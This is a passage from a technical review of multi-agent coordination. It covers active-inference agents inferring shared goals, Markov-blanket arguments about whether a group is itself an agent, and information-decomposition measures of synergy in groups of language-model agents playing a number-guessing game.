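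Maisto and colleagues note that they added no special reward for signalling, but the result depends on their decision to represent both agents' buttons as one joint goal. The leader already knows its own button, so its remaining uncertainty is about the follower's, and it can reduce that uncertainty by informing the follower.

Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, tried something simpler. Their two agents cook soup in five *Overcooked* kitchens, and each lets its partner's apparent goals influence its own. They call this "belief resonance":

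new belief = own belief + k × (inferred belief − own belief),

where k is the agent's susceptibility, from 0 to 1. An agent that is 50% sure it should make tomato soup, and sees a partner who seems 90% set on it, moves to 70% if k is 0.5. The agent then checks the result against what it can do in the kitchen. The model weighs predictions against evidence using a form of free energy, but does not score whole plans by expected free energy.

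When both agents knew the orders, resonance made little difference. When only one knew them, the team did worse without resonance, and the best resonance settings recovered most of the loss in four of the five kitchens. The informed agent did best with a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1, while the best value for its partner ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the kitchen. When both values were above about 0.6, performance collapsed because each agent tried to follow the other.

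In the fifth kitchen, one agent could reach only the ingredients and the other only the pots. The researchers were surprised that the pair could make soup there even with resonance switched off. The only useful thing the first agent could do was hand over an ingredient, but an observer might easily have thought the pair had a joint plan.

Pöppel and colleagues also compared their agents with Bayesian Delegation in the salad kitchens. With the best susceptibilities, their agents finished 89% of tasks, in an average of 61 steps. Bayesian Delegation finished 92%, in an average of 37 steps, but needed about 56 seconds of computing per step, while their agents needed 0.02 seconds. The 89% somewhat overstates their agents' performance, because the researchers tried every pair of susceptibilities in steps of 0.1 and reported the best pair for each task. Without resonance, their agents finished 76%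 of tasks.

Work on such agents continues. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, a 2025 paper, presents a framework for cooperation among several agents.

### Where the possible goals come from

In all these designs, agents can coordinate without a central controller, and often without messages, by inferring a goal or a division of labour. But they choose from a list that the designers wrote. Maisto and colleagues supplied the four joint goals, and Wang and colleagues supplied the recipes and their steps. The simulations therefore explain how agents might converge on a shared goal, but not how they might invent one.

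An agent also cannot infer a goal that is missing from its list. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a missing goal, which has a prior of zero, stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose A is taking the table to a window, but B considers only the wall and the door. Neither goal explains A's steps well: each step has a probability of 10% if the goal is the wall and 5% if it is the door. After five such steps, the odds favour the wall by 32 to 1, and B is 97% sure of a goal that A does not have.

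B can also wrongly infer that there is a joint goal. If A is only clearing a path to its charger, but B's list of possible goals contains only shared ones, B will conclude that they are working together. The players in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' games are less likely to make this mistake because they also consider that the other player may be competing. A designer could likewise add "each is pursuing its own end" to B's list.

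### Sharing beliefs, and sharing mistakes

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) shows how things can go wrong when agents tell each other what they believe. In the paper, active-inference agents search a network of locations for an object, and each treats the others' beliefs as further observations.

Agents that share beliefs can become overconfident by double counting. Suppose two robots both start with a 60% belief that a tool is on shelf 1 and 40% that it is on shelf 2, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If each tells the other its belief and treats the message it receives as new evidence, both multiply their odds by 1.5 and reach 69%. After a second exchange they are at 84%, and after a third at 96%, although neither has checked the shelves. Çatal and colleagues found this kind of echo chamber with two agents that could not move to collect more evidence.

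Shared beliefs can also outweigh what an agent sees. In a simulation with four agents, all began strongly convinced that the object was at one location. Each eventually went there and failed to see it, but messages from the others kept it convinced. In the two-shelf example, if a robot's sensor is right 80% of the time, seeing no tool on shelf 1 should divide the odds that the tool is there by four, but a message from one partner who is 95% sure it is there multiplies them by 19.

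This risk also arises outside active inference. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) reports simulations using a different model, in which agents formed more echo chambers when they exchanged beliefs as well as opinions. When each agent also had to keep its beliefs and opinions consistent, even more belief echo chambers formed, but they were smaller.

Çatal and colleagues address this by having agents share only the likelihood, meaning what the latest observation implies, without the sender's prior. A robot that has not looked therefore has nothing to add, and the 60% belief stays at 60%. When they repeated both simulations with this change, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared.

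Across all combinations of starting positions and object locations, however, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared full beliefs. Both did better than agents that did not communicate. The researchers had set up the two failures by giving every agent the same misleading prior, so it is unclear how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. Sharing likelihoods also works only if the observations are independent, since two robots relying on the same faulty camera would still count one error twice.

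## Simulations that treat a group as one active-inference agent

Some proponents of active inference hold that a group can itself be an active-inference agent, with a generative model that belongs to no member. This goes further than models in which agents infer a shared goal from one another's movements, because those agents remain separate and each has its own generative model. The proponents rely on the free energy principle, according to which any system that maintains a stable boundary behaves as if it were minimising free energy. If the principle covers cells and brains, it should also cover a group with its own boundary.

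### Drawing the boundary of a group

The boundary in question is a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside for anyone who knows those states. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) writes μ for what is inside, η for what is outside and b for the blanket, and gives the condition as

P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) × P(μ | b).

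Suppose four robots are moving a table through a warehouse. A scout watches the route with a camera. Two planners in a windowless back room receive the scout's readings by radio and choose a route together. A pusher with no sensors of its own receives their choice by radio and pushes the table.

The camera is right 90% of the time. The planners choose a detour 80% of the time after the reading "blocked" and 20% of the time after "clear". They therefore choose a detour 74% of the time when the route is blocked (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% of the time when it is clear, so their choice carries information about the route. But given the reading "blocked", the probability of a detour is 80% whether or not the camera was right, so the reading screens the planners off from the route. The planners, in turn, can affect the table only through the pusher.

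| Part of the model | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| External states | The table, the route and the rest of the warehouse |
| Sensory states (blanket) | The scout's camera readings |
| Active states (blanket) | The pusher's pushes |
| Internal states | The planners' beliefs, the radio messages, and the inner workings of the scout and the pusher |

If one planner had a window, the group's sensory states would also have to include what that planner saw through it. The group would still have a Markov blanket, but a larger one. In a team of language-model agents that can all browse the web, every member has some states that interact directly with the world outside the group.

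If the planners remember earlier readings, their beliefs may contain information about the route that the latest reading lacks. In that case, their beliefs and the route are no longer independent given the latest reading. They are independent again if b covers the whole history of readings and pushes. *Metacognitive particles* defines blankets over such histories, but much of the literature defines them over states at a single moment and assumes that a blanket arises wherever the inside and the outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) challenges that assumption with two standard models of systems out of equilibrium.

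### Three conditions for a larger agent

Even with a blanket, a group needs more before the mathematics of a single agent applies to it. Writing for engineers, de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives three conditions under which several active-inference agents together can count as a larger one:

- **E1, blanket-mediated coupling.** The agents influence one another only through their blankets. One agent acts on something they share, such as a radio channel, and another senses the change. Nothing links their internal states directly.
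- **E2, timescale separation.** Each agent's own inference runs faster than the exchanges between agents. The planners, for example, finish thinking before the next message arrives, so a model of the group can average over their intermediate thoughts.
- **E3, collective steady state.** The long-run probabilities of the group's states stay constant, even though energy keeps flowing through it. The group therefore keeps returning to a recognisable pattern.

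E1 gives the group a blanket made up of all the members' outward-facing sensory and active states. Everything that faces inward, including the radio channel, becomes internal to the group. E2 yields slower variables that describe the group as a whole, and E3 lets the same equation of motion apply to the group and to each member. De Vries hopes engineers could then build large systems, such as a robot football team, from one kind of component, but reports no comparisons with existing methods.

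Language-model agents that have separate contexts and communicate by message come close to meeting E1. E3 is harder for them to meet because a team that starts a task, finishes it and shuts down has no steady state to return to. According to *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025), versions of the free energy principle based on whole histories don't require a steady state, so E3 may be stricter than necessary.

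### Two agents looking for food

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, asked which abilities of individual agents help a group minimise free energy. They put two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent wanted to reach either of two food sources, one that both agents wanted and one that only it wanted. Neither agent knew its own position. Each had a chemical sensor that gave a yes-or-no signal at each step, and could see how far away its partner was and which way it had just moved. One agent had a perceptiveness of 0.99 and the other 0.05.

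Kaufmann and colleagues switched two abilities on and off and ran each of the four combinations 180 times. *Theory of mind* let the weak agent learn from the strong one. If the strong agent stopped, it had probably reached one of its targets, and the weak agent could work out its own position from the distance between them. A parameter from 0 to 1 controlled how much weight an agent gave its partner's behaviour, and the researchers set it to 0.2 for the weak agent and 0 for the strong one. *Goal alignment* made both agents ignore their private targets.

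With theory of mind alone, the weak agent settled on a target sooner, but the group's score did not appear to improve. With goal alignment alone, the group's score clearly improved, but the weak agent was slower than with theory of mind alone. With both, the group and the weak agent did well. In one such run, the strong agent had located itself by about step 50 and the weak one by about step 150.

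Kaufmann and colleagues scored the group by imagining many copies of the pair, each in its own world. They treated the distribution of all the agents' distances from their food as the group's belief, and gave the group a generative model in which short distances are likely. The group's free energy is the mismatch between this belief and the generative model. A complete run of the simulation counts as one step of inference by the group.

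This is a weak sense of group agency. The pairs never interact with one another, and Kaufmann and colleagues state that the system has no sensory or active states, so it has no surroundings to represent or act on. The score mainly measures how closely the agents gather at the shared food, so removing their private targets was almost certain to improve it. The theory-of-mind result is more informative because it shows that one member can get better at inference without improving the group's performance at its task.

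### An exact match that breaks easily

Some proponents of active inference claim that a group of Bayesian agents always forms a larger Bayesian agent. In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to construct one case where they could prove a link between the individual and group levels.

Each of their agents is in one of two states, "up" or "down", and sees the states of its neighbours. It assumes that a single hidden state lies behind everything it sees, and calculates the probability that this hidden state is "up":

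P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γD))).

Here D is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, γ is how reliable the agent takes them to be, and ζ is its prior leaning. The agent then goes up with that probability. For example, if γ is 0.5, ζ is 0, three neighbours are up and one is down, then D is 2 and the agent goes up 88% of the time.

Physicists use the same formula to simulate spin glasses, models of many small magnets that push one another to point the same way or opposite ways. The agents therefore behave like a spin glass. If they update one at a time, the probability that the group visits a given configuration depends only on that configuration's energy. When agents rate different neighbours as more or less reliable, the group becomes a Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that performs inference by sampling. If an experimenter holds some agents fixed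 to represent data, the rest sample configurations from the correct Bayesian posterior given that data, even though no single agent has a model of those configurations.

The match is exact, but it depends on any two agents rating each other as equally reliable, the agents updating one at a time, and each agent assuming one hidden state behind all its neighbours.

The timing of updates affects how often agents agree. In a pair with γ = 0.5 and ζ = 0, each agent copies the other's current state with 73% probability. If they take turns, they agree 73% of the time in the long run, as the energy formula predicts. If they update simultaneously, each copies the state the other had before the update, and they agree only 50% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

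Heins and colleagues conclude that only the members of their system are active-inference agents. They call the group a passive agent because it estimates hidden states but chooses no actions. They point out that this conclusion conflicts with the claim that such systems consist of active-inference agents at every level.

### Fitting one agent to a group's choices

Waade and colleagues gave their group something to act on. They also had to deal with the fact that researchers write the members' generative models but nobody writes the group's, a problem that earlier simulations had avoided. They borrowed a method that computational psychiatrists use to estimate the parameters of a person's decision-making from the person's choices, and applied it to the group.

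The group played a slot machine with three arms, which paid out the preferred outcome with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member relayed each outcome to between 4 and 100 internal members, all active-inference agents, which each voted for an arm. A last member then pulled one arm, choosing each with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. The first and last members formed a Markov blanket that the researchers had built by hand.

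Waade and colleagues then fitted a single active-inference agent to the outcomes and pulls, and estimated its *action precision*, α, which sets how reliably it picks the option it considers best, much as β does in inverse planning. In a preliminary test on simulated agents with known α, they could recover values between 0 and 1. Above 1, behaviour was so nearly deterministic that the estimates clustered around 2 or 4 regardless of the true value. They therefore kept the members' α between 0 and 1, and ran four experiments, each with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 100.

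| Experiment | Estimated α of the group |
|---|---|
| All members have the same α | Equal to the members' α |
| Members' α varies | Rises with the members' mean, but less than proportionally |
| The arm with the most votes always wins | Much higher than the members' mean, and more so in larger groups |
| Members prefer different outcomes | Much lower than the members' mean |

A simple calculation reproduces the first and third results. Suppose each member votes for the best arm with probability 60% and for each of the others with probability 20%. If the last member pulls arms in proportion to votes, the group also pulls the best arm 60% of the time, whatever its size. If the arm with the most votes always wins, a group of 100 pulls the best arm almost every time. De Vries expects larger groups to respond more deterministically because the members' fluctuations average out. In these simulations,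 that happened only when the arm with the most votes always won.

The fourth result exposes a weakness in the method, which can make a divided group look like a single imprecise agent. The fitted model assumed that the group preferred the same outcome as in the other experiments. When half the members wanted one outcome and half wanted the other, their votes cancelled out, and the fit showed this as imprecision. Waade and colleagues recognise a similar ambiguity, in that an agent with no preferences would behave just like one with a very low α.

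The fit also does not test whether the group is an agent, because it returns a value of α for any record of choices. Waade and colleagues compared no rival models, for brevity. One obvious rival is a model that chooses at random with fixed probabilities, like a loaded die. If it chose the best arm as often as the group did, it would fit the record equally well, because the members already knew each arm's odds and could not learn new ones, so an outcome gave them no reason to change their votes.

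### A school of fish that finds the dark

*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) starts from group members that do not perform inference, unlike the active-inference agents in the simulations above. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dim water but individually cannot tell which direction is darker. In a 2013 model by Berdahl and colleagues, each simulated fish swims faster in brighter water, moves towards its neighbours and aligns with them. The school still follows a moving patch of shade.

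Heins proposes that the school as a whole infers the direction of darker water from differences in its members' speeds. For two fish,

v₁ − v₂ ≈ κ × g × d,

where d is the distance from the second fish to the first, g is the increase in darkness per unit of distance along the line between them, and κ is the change in speed per unit of darkness. Suppose κ is −0.5 and the first fish, 4 units east of the second, is slower by 1. Then g is 0.5, so the water gets darker towards the east. A pair can't reveal how the darkness changes from north to south, but a third fish off the line can. The proposed model combines such evidence from four overlapping patches of the school, giving more weight to the more precise patches. It predicts that the school will head in a direction between its previous course and the inferred direction of darker water.

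Heins ran 64 simulations at each of seven school sizes, doubling from 4 fish to 256, and compared the model's estimates with the true direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. For the school as a whole, the cosine averaged 0.97 with 64 fish but 0.54 with 256, partly because the true direction varies across a large school. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish in the 64-fish runs, the average fell to about 0.01, so the speed differences carry the information about direction.

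The model was much worse at estimating its own uncertainty. In a well-calibrated model, the average squared error divided by its estimated variance should be 1. Within the patches, this ratio rose above 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128. In one check of the whole school with 64 fish, the ratio was about 16, and regions that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time did so only 47% of the time. Heins writes that uncertainty estimates that fail to track the errors would count against the theory, and by that standard these results already count against its present version.

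Schools found darker water, experiencing about 1.3 times as much darkness as a control field would have given them, and larger schools were better at finding it. The advantage disappeared when Heins scored the same movements against an unrelated light field. To connect this result with the inference model, Heins averaged the alignment between the predicted heading and the true direction of darker water at each school size, then fitted a straight line predicting darkness exposure from that average. The line accounted for about 90% of the variation in exposure (R² ≈ 0.90).

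That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the line relates only seven averages, one for each school size. Heins estimated the line on half of the runs and tested it on the other half, but had also used the second half to choose among 20 versions of the model. Any quantity that changes steadily with school size might also have fit well.

The estimate of darkness is also Heins's own calculation from the positions and speeds of the fish, and an observer can read information from a system that the system does not use. Heins therefore proposes a direct test, which nobody has yet run on the school. Researchers would fix a rule for translating the school's physical state into a belief. They would then check whether letting the school move and translating its new state gives the same belief as translating its initial state and updating that belief by approximate Bayesian inference. Causal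 abstraction places a similar requirement on a simpler model.

### Does a blanket mark a real boundary?

Waade and colleagues decided where the group's Markov blanket was in their simulations. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that blankets in general belong to models, and that the free energy literature has mistaken them for boundaries in the world.

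Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in the 1980s to help reason about networks of variables. In a directed network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg and colleagues adapt one of Pearl's examples. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, either movement or a power surge may set off the alarm, and the alarm may lead a neighbour to phone. The blanket of "movement" is therefore the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about the movement from the neighbour's call, but the four do not form a physical boundary around the movement.

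Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket a "Pearl blanket", and use "Friston blanket" for the supposed real boundary between an agent and its environment. They distinguish inference *with* a model, in which a scientist uses a model to learn about a system, from inference *within* a model, in which the system itself infers what lies beyond its boundary. Only inference within a model could show where an agent ends, and it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. In the warehouse, an investigator who forgot about a planner's window would still find a blanket in the model, but it would put the robots' boundary in the wrong place.

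*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of blanket are one construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change over time. It also defends an instrumentalist reading of the free energy principle, on which the principle is a useful modelling tool. This keeps the mathematics but gives up the stronger claim that a group with a blanket really is an agent. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) describes a continuum between the two readings. A modeller can bring a blanket closer to a real boundary by adding features that matter for the system, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane. For a team of software agents, the counterpart might be access controls that the team itself maintains.

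*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) emphasizes the difference between observing and intervening. An agent needs a causal model of its boundary, as well as of the world, to work out what its own actions cause. By this standard, the four robots should be able to tell whether their pusher or a stranger moved the table. If no part of the group tracks this difference, the boundary exists only for the investigator.

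Blankets may also be too common to single out agents. *One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) reports a proof that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gains dimensions. The proof covers "soft" blankets, which may be imperfect, and an index measures how far each one is from a perfect blanket. Ramstead uses this result to defend the free energy principle against the objection that some interesting systems have no blanket. But if nearly every large system has one, then finding one around a group of agents is weak evidence that the group is itself an agent.

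Researchers could use an algorithm to find the boundary instead of choosing it by hand. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes algorithms that look for Markov blankets in data and allow them to change over time. A flame, for example, can keep its boundary while the matter in it is replaced. Such a method might suit groups that members join and leave, but it would not show which of the blankets it finds belong to agents.

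### When the one-agent description predicts better

It is therefore easy to describe a group as an active-inference agent, but harder to show that this description predicts the group's behaviour better than rival descriptions do on data not used to choose it.

Suppose a group playing the slot machine pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the other two 20%. The one-agent model and the loaded die fit this record equally well. An experimenter then swaps the odds of the best arm and the second arm and gives the members time to learn the change, which the members in Waade and colleagues' simulations could not do. The one-agent model predicts that the group will come to pull the second arm 60% of the time, while the die predicts no change. If the group does switch, the one-agent model's average log probability per pull is −0.95 and the die's is −1.39. After 100 pulls, the evidence favours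 the one-agent model by a factor of more than a billion billion.

Predicting the pulls better than a die is a weak test. A model of each member separately may predict them as well as the group model or better, since it can also represent disagreements that the group model treats as noise. The group model's advantage would then have to be its simplicity. For example, it might predict the choices of 100 members with one preference and one precision, and continue to do so when members are replaced. For the fish, the model to compare against is Berdahl and colleagues' own set of rules for speed, attraction and alignment. Those rules generated the data, so no other model can predict the simulated school more accurately on average. The inference model could still be useful if it predicted the school's response to new light fields from far fewer variables, with its parameters fixed beforehand.

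Such tests should be easier with software agents than with fish. If a harness records every tool call and result, researchers have a complete log of what crosses the group's boundary, and they can rerun the same group with different payoffs or with some members replaced.

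## Information measures of unity in groups of language models

To fit a one-agent model to a group, an investigator has to assign the group a goal. With information theory, researchers can look for unity without doing so. They record what each member does and check whether the members' actions predict what happens next better when considered together than when considered one at a time.

### Mutual information, redundancy and synergy

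Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the *entropy* of Y, the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing how the coin landed removes that uncertainty, so it gives 1 bit of information about the toss, while seeing how a different coin landed gives none.

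Suppose two people each flip a coin, and a lamp comes on only if the coins differ, a rule called *exclusive-or*. Seeing just one coin doesn't help anyone predict the lamp, because the other coin is equally likely to match or differ. Each coin alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the lamp, but the two together give 1 bit. This is synergy, information that several sources give only together. If the lamp instead followed a single coin that both people had seen, either of them could supply the whole bit, and their information would be redundant.

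Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

This is *partial information decomposition*. Mutual information gives only three equations for the four unknowns. One is the total above, and the other two set each source's information equal to its unique part plus the redundancy. One of the parts therefore needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome of the target, averaged over the outcomes. Critics soon found cases where this gives strange answers. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches proposed since 2010 and find no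 consensus on the best one.

### Three measures of a group

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used these ideas to study agents playing a number-guessing game. The group variable, V, is the gap between the sum of the agents' guesses and a target. Riedl calculated three main quantities:

1. *Pair synergy* is what two agents' current guesses reveal about the pair's next guesses only when taken together. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
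2. *Whole minus parts* is what V reveals about its own next value, minus the sum of what each agent's current guess reveals about that value.
3. *Triplet gain* is what three agents' current guesses jointly reveal about the next V, minus what the most informative pair among them reveals.

A positive score does not by itself show that the members affect one another. Suppose someone flips three coins, leaves them on a table and looks again later. No coin affects another, but all three measures are positive if V is the number of heads.

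| Measure | Calculation for the three coins | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pair synergy | 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 | 1 |
| Whole minus parts | 1.81 − 3 × 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Triplet gain | 1.81 − 0.81 | 1 |

In the first row, the two coins together give 2 bits of information about how both will look later, and each alone gives 1. Williams and Beer's definition counts 1 bit as redundant because each coin gives 1 bit about every outcome, even though the two bits are different. Liardi and colleagues describe this false redundancy as a well-known objection to the definition. The false redundancy also creates a false bit of synergy, because the four parts must add up to 2. Riedl's alternative definition, which takes the smaller of the two sources' mutual information, gives the same result. The evidence therefore depends on comparing each score with the score unconnected agents would get.

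### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's main experiment, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

Agents that all use the same search strategy can get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must sum to 83, and every agent searches by halving the range. They all guess 25, then 12, then 6, then 9, and end up moving between 8 and 9, for sums of 80 and 90. To reach 83, seven agents would have to guess 8 while three guess 9. Simulated agents that follow this search mechanically generally succeed only if the target is divisible by the group size.

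Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. The second gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. The third kept the personas and added a prompt to think about what others might guess and adjust to complement them. No group received this prompt without personas, so the experiment cannot show what effect the prompt has on its own.

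All three versions told the agents to help their group reach the number. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) points out that the agents therefore knew they belonged to a group. The experiment can show how agents coordinate on a goal they are given, but not whether they would form a goal themselves.

### Results by condition

The success rate did not differ significantly between conditions, but the information measures did. Each p-value in the table is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

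| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Personas | Personas and prompt about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole minus parts, above shuffled data | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Triplets' information about the next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |
| Triplet gain | slightly positive | about zero | about zero |

Three agents' guesses helped to predict the group's next error only in the condition with the prompt about others. Since Riedl assigned the instructions at random, this is good evidence that the prompt changed how the groups behaved. But the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned with the group's overall signal, and describes the resulting state as robust but "informationally redundant". Pair synergy was least common in this condition.

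Agents also differed more consistently from one another when they had personas, and most of all with the added prompt. Some regularly guessed higher than others, and agents changed their guesses at different rates. One agent wrote that if somebody else chose 9 or 10, its own 8 would help cover the lower part. The prompt had asked for this kind of reasoning, so the remark is weak evidence of a spontaneous division of labour.

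For the whole-minus-parts measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl relies instead on a combined test across groups, which gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. A combined p-value this small can come from a few extremely small p-values or from many moderately small ones, so it does not show that a typical group had the effect.

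The link with performance is also tentative. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often (p = 0.014). This fits the game, since agents need to respond to the same feedback, but not all in the same way. A separate analysis of whether the prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

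### Other models and group sizes

Riedl repeated the experiment with four more models, using 100 groups per condition. The table gives their success rates.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and prompt about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The prompt about others outperformed personas alone for only one model, by two percentage points. When Riedl combined the groups, pair synergy was significant for every model. This included Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups mostly swung between too high and too low until the game ended, so a group can have whatever this measure detects and still fail. The combined test of whole minus parts showed an effect for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 but not for Gemini, the most successful of the four models. A different test showed an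 effect for Gemini in both persona conditions.

Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles. When an agent was told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it would look for a mistake in the instructions instead of considering that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl therefore told Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves re-evaluating it more than once. Qwen3 had the strongest pair synergy of the four models, but this instruction may have inflated it, because agents that merely repeat themselves can score highly, as the coins do.

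Before the main experiment, Riedl tested groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents at 11 randomness settings, in 7,150 games. Each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 37% of those for a group of 3. Riedl used these games to measure success, so the results do not show how synergy changes with group size.

### What shuffling can rule out

To estimate what unconnected agents would score, Riedl shuffled the records in two ways. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which removes any lasting roles. The other rearranged the rounds. Riedl says this preserves each agent's own dynamics, but the procedure in the appendix moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together, which breaks half of the links between consecutive rounds.

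The block shuffle disrupts each agent's own habits as well as any links between agents. If two unconnected agents each stay above or below their fair share with 90% probability from one round to the next, their pair synergy in a long record is 0.53 bits, but about 0.14 bits after the shuffle. The drop looks like evidence of coordination, although the agents never affected each other. Shifting each agent's whole record by a different number of rounds would keep the habits and break only the links between agents.

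Agents that change in similar ways over time cause a related problem. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one agent's past helps predict another's next action, beyond what the other agent's own past predicts. The paper compared learning agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced one another. An ordinary shuffling test gave false positives for almost 100% of pairs, because all the agents gradually explored less as they learned. Shuffling only within blocks of training time preserves this overall drift. It cut the false positive rate to between 5% and 6% in two games, close to the intended 5%, but the rate was still almost 10% in a version with four learners.

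Riedl uses different measures, but agents that search by halving also drift, since their steps get smaller. Riedl subtracts a straight-line trend from each agent's record, which removes only part of this pattern, and therefore also compares the agents with simulated ones that search mechanically. In that comparison, with guesses divided into three categories instead of the usual two, pair synergy was significant only with the prompt about others (p = 0.025). With the straight-line correction and the same three categories, it was significant only in the other two conditions. Riedl prefers the comparison with simulated agents because it better isolates coordination. That is reasonable, but because the result reverses with the choice of correction, it is weak evidence about which instructions produce synergy.

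### Short records and hidden synergy

Short games also inflate estimates of mutual information. If someone flips two unrelated pairs of coins 15 times and applies the formula directly, the pairs will appear to share about half a bit on average. The error grows with the number of possible combinations, so Riedl studies pairs and triplets and sorts guesses into only two or three categories. Riedl also uses statistical corrections, but sorting guesses so coarsely can still hide differences between agents.

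The whole-minus-parts measure can also miss real synergy. Suppose ten agents' guesses contain 0.5 bits of synergy about the next group error, and each guess also contains the same 0.1 bits on its own. Together the guesses contain 0.6 bits, but the measure subtracts the shared 0.1 bits ten times, giving a score of −0.4. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the repeated information, here nine times 0.1 bits, which raises the score to 0.5. A negative score on the original measure is therefore inconclusive, especially for large groups of copies that tend to act alike.

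The choice of group variable matters just as much. For the three untouched coins, whole minus parts is 0.88 if V is the number of heads, 1 if V is whether that number is odd, and 0 if V is the first coin. Riedl used the group error, which is natural for this game and relevant to success, and also tried a statistical summary of the guesses. For agents building software or answering email, several group variables might seem equally natural.

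When agents communicate, text may be a better thing to measure than numbers. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends transfer entropy and information decomposition to text by having a model predict a speaker's next message with and without access to what others said. Such predictions do not show that one agent influenced another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites work by Lowe and colleagues in which a signal carried information about its sender without affecting its receiver.

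### Evidence from people and newer models

All of Riedl's models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the three measures on newer ones. The closest follow-up, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), compared people with models about as old as Riedl's in groups of 2 to 17, but did not calculate synergy. Players learned the exact error in some games and only its direction in others.

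Small groups of models often finished sooner than people when told only the direction of the error. The best model needed 6.7 rounds on average, against 9.3 for people. People benefited much more than models from knowing the exact error. They also changed their guesses less often as they approached the target. In large groups given exact errors, 19% of human players kept the same guess throughout a game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model agent kept the same guess for a whole game, and mixing different models did not help.

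Maini and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to keep its guess more often. Groups generally did best when their members were moderately willing to keep their guesses. This result supports Riedl's view that a group needs both responsiveness and difference. It is stronger evidence than a correlation with synergy because the researchers changed the model's behaviour directly.

Newer models may also respond differently to a prompt about other players. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) found that models released before mid-2025 failed every task in a set of theory-of-mind tests, while later ones modelled other minds about as well as people did. Most of Riedl's models were released before then. A current model might consider the other players without being prompted, or it might overthink the problem as Qwen3 did.

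### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and the complexity scientist Fernando Rosas argue for a common standard. They object that researchers use "synergy" for quite different things, including a team's advantage over its members and interactions between parts of one neural network, so their claims can't be compared. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

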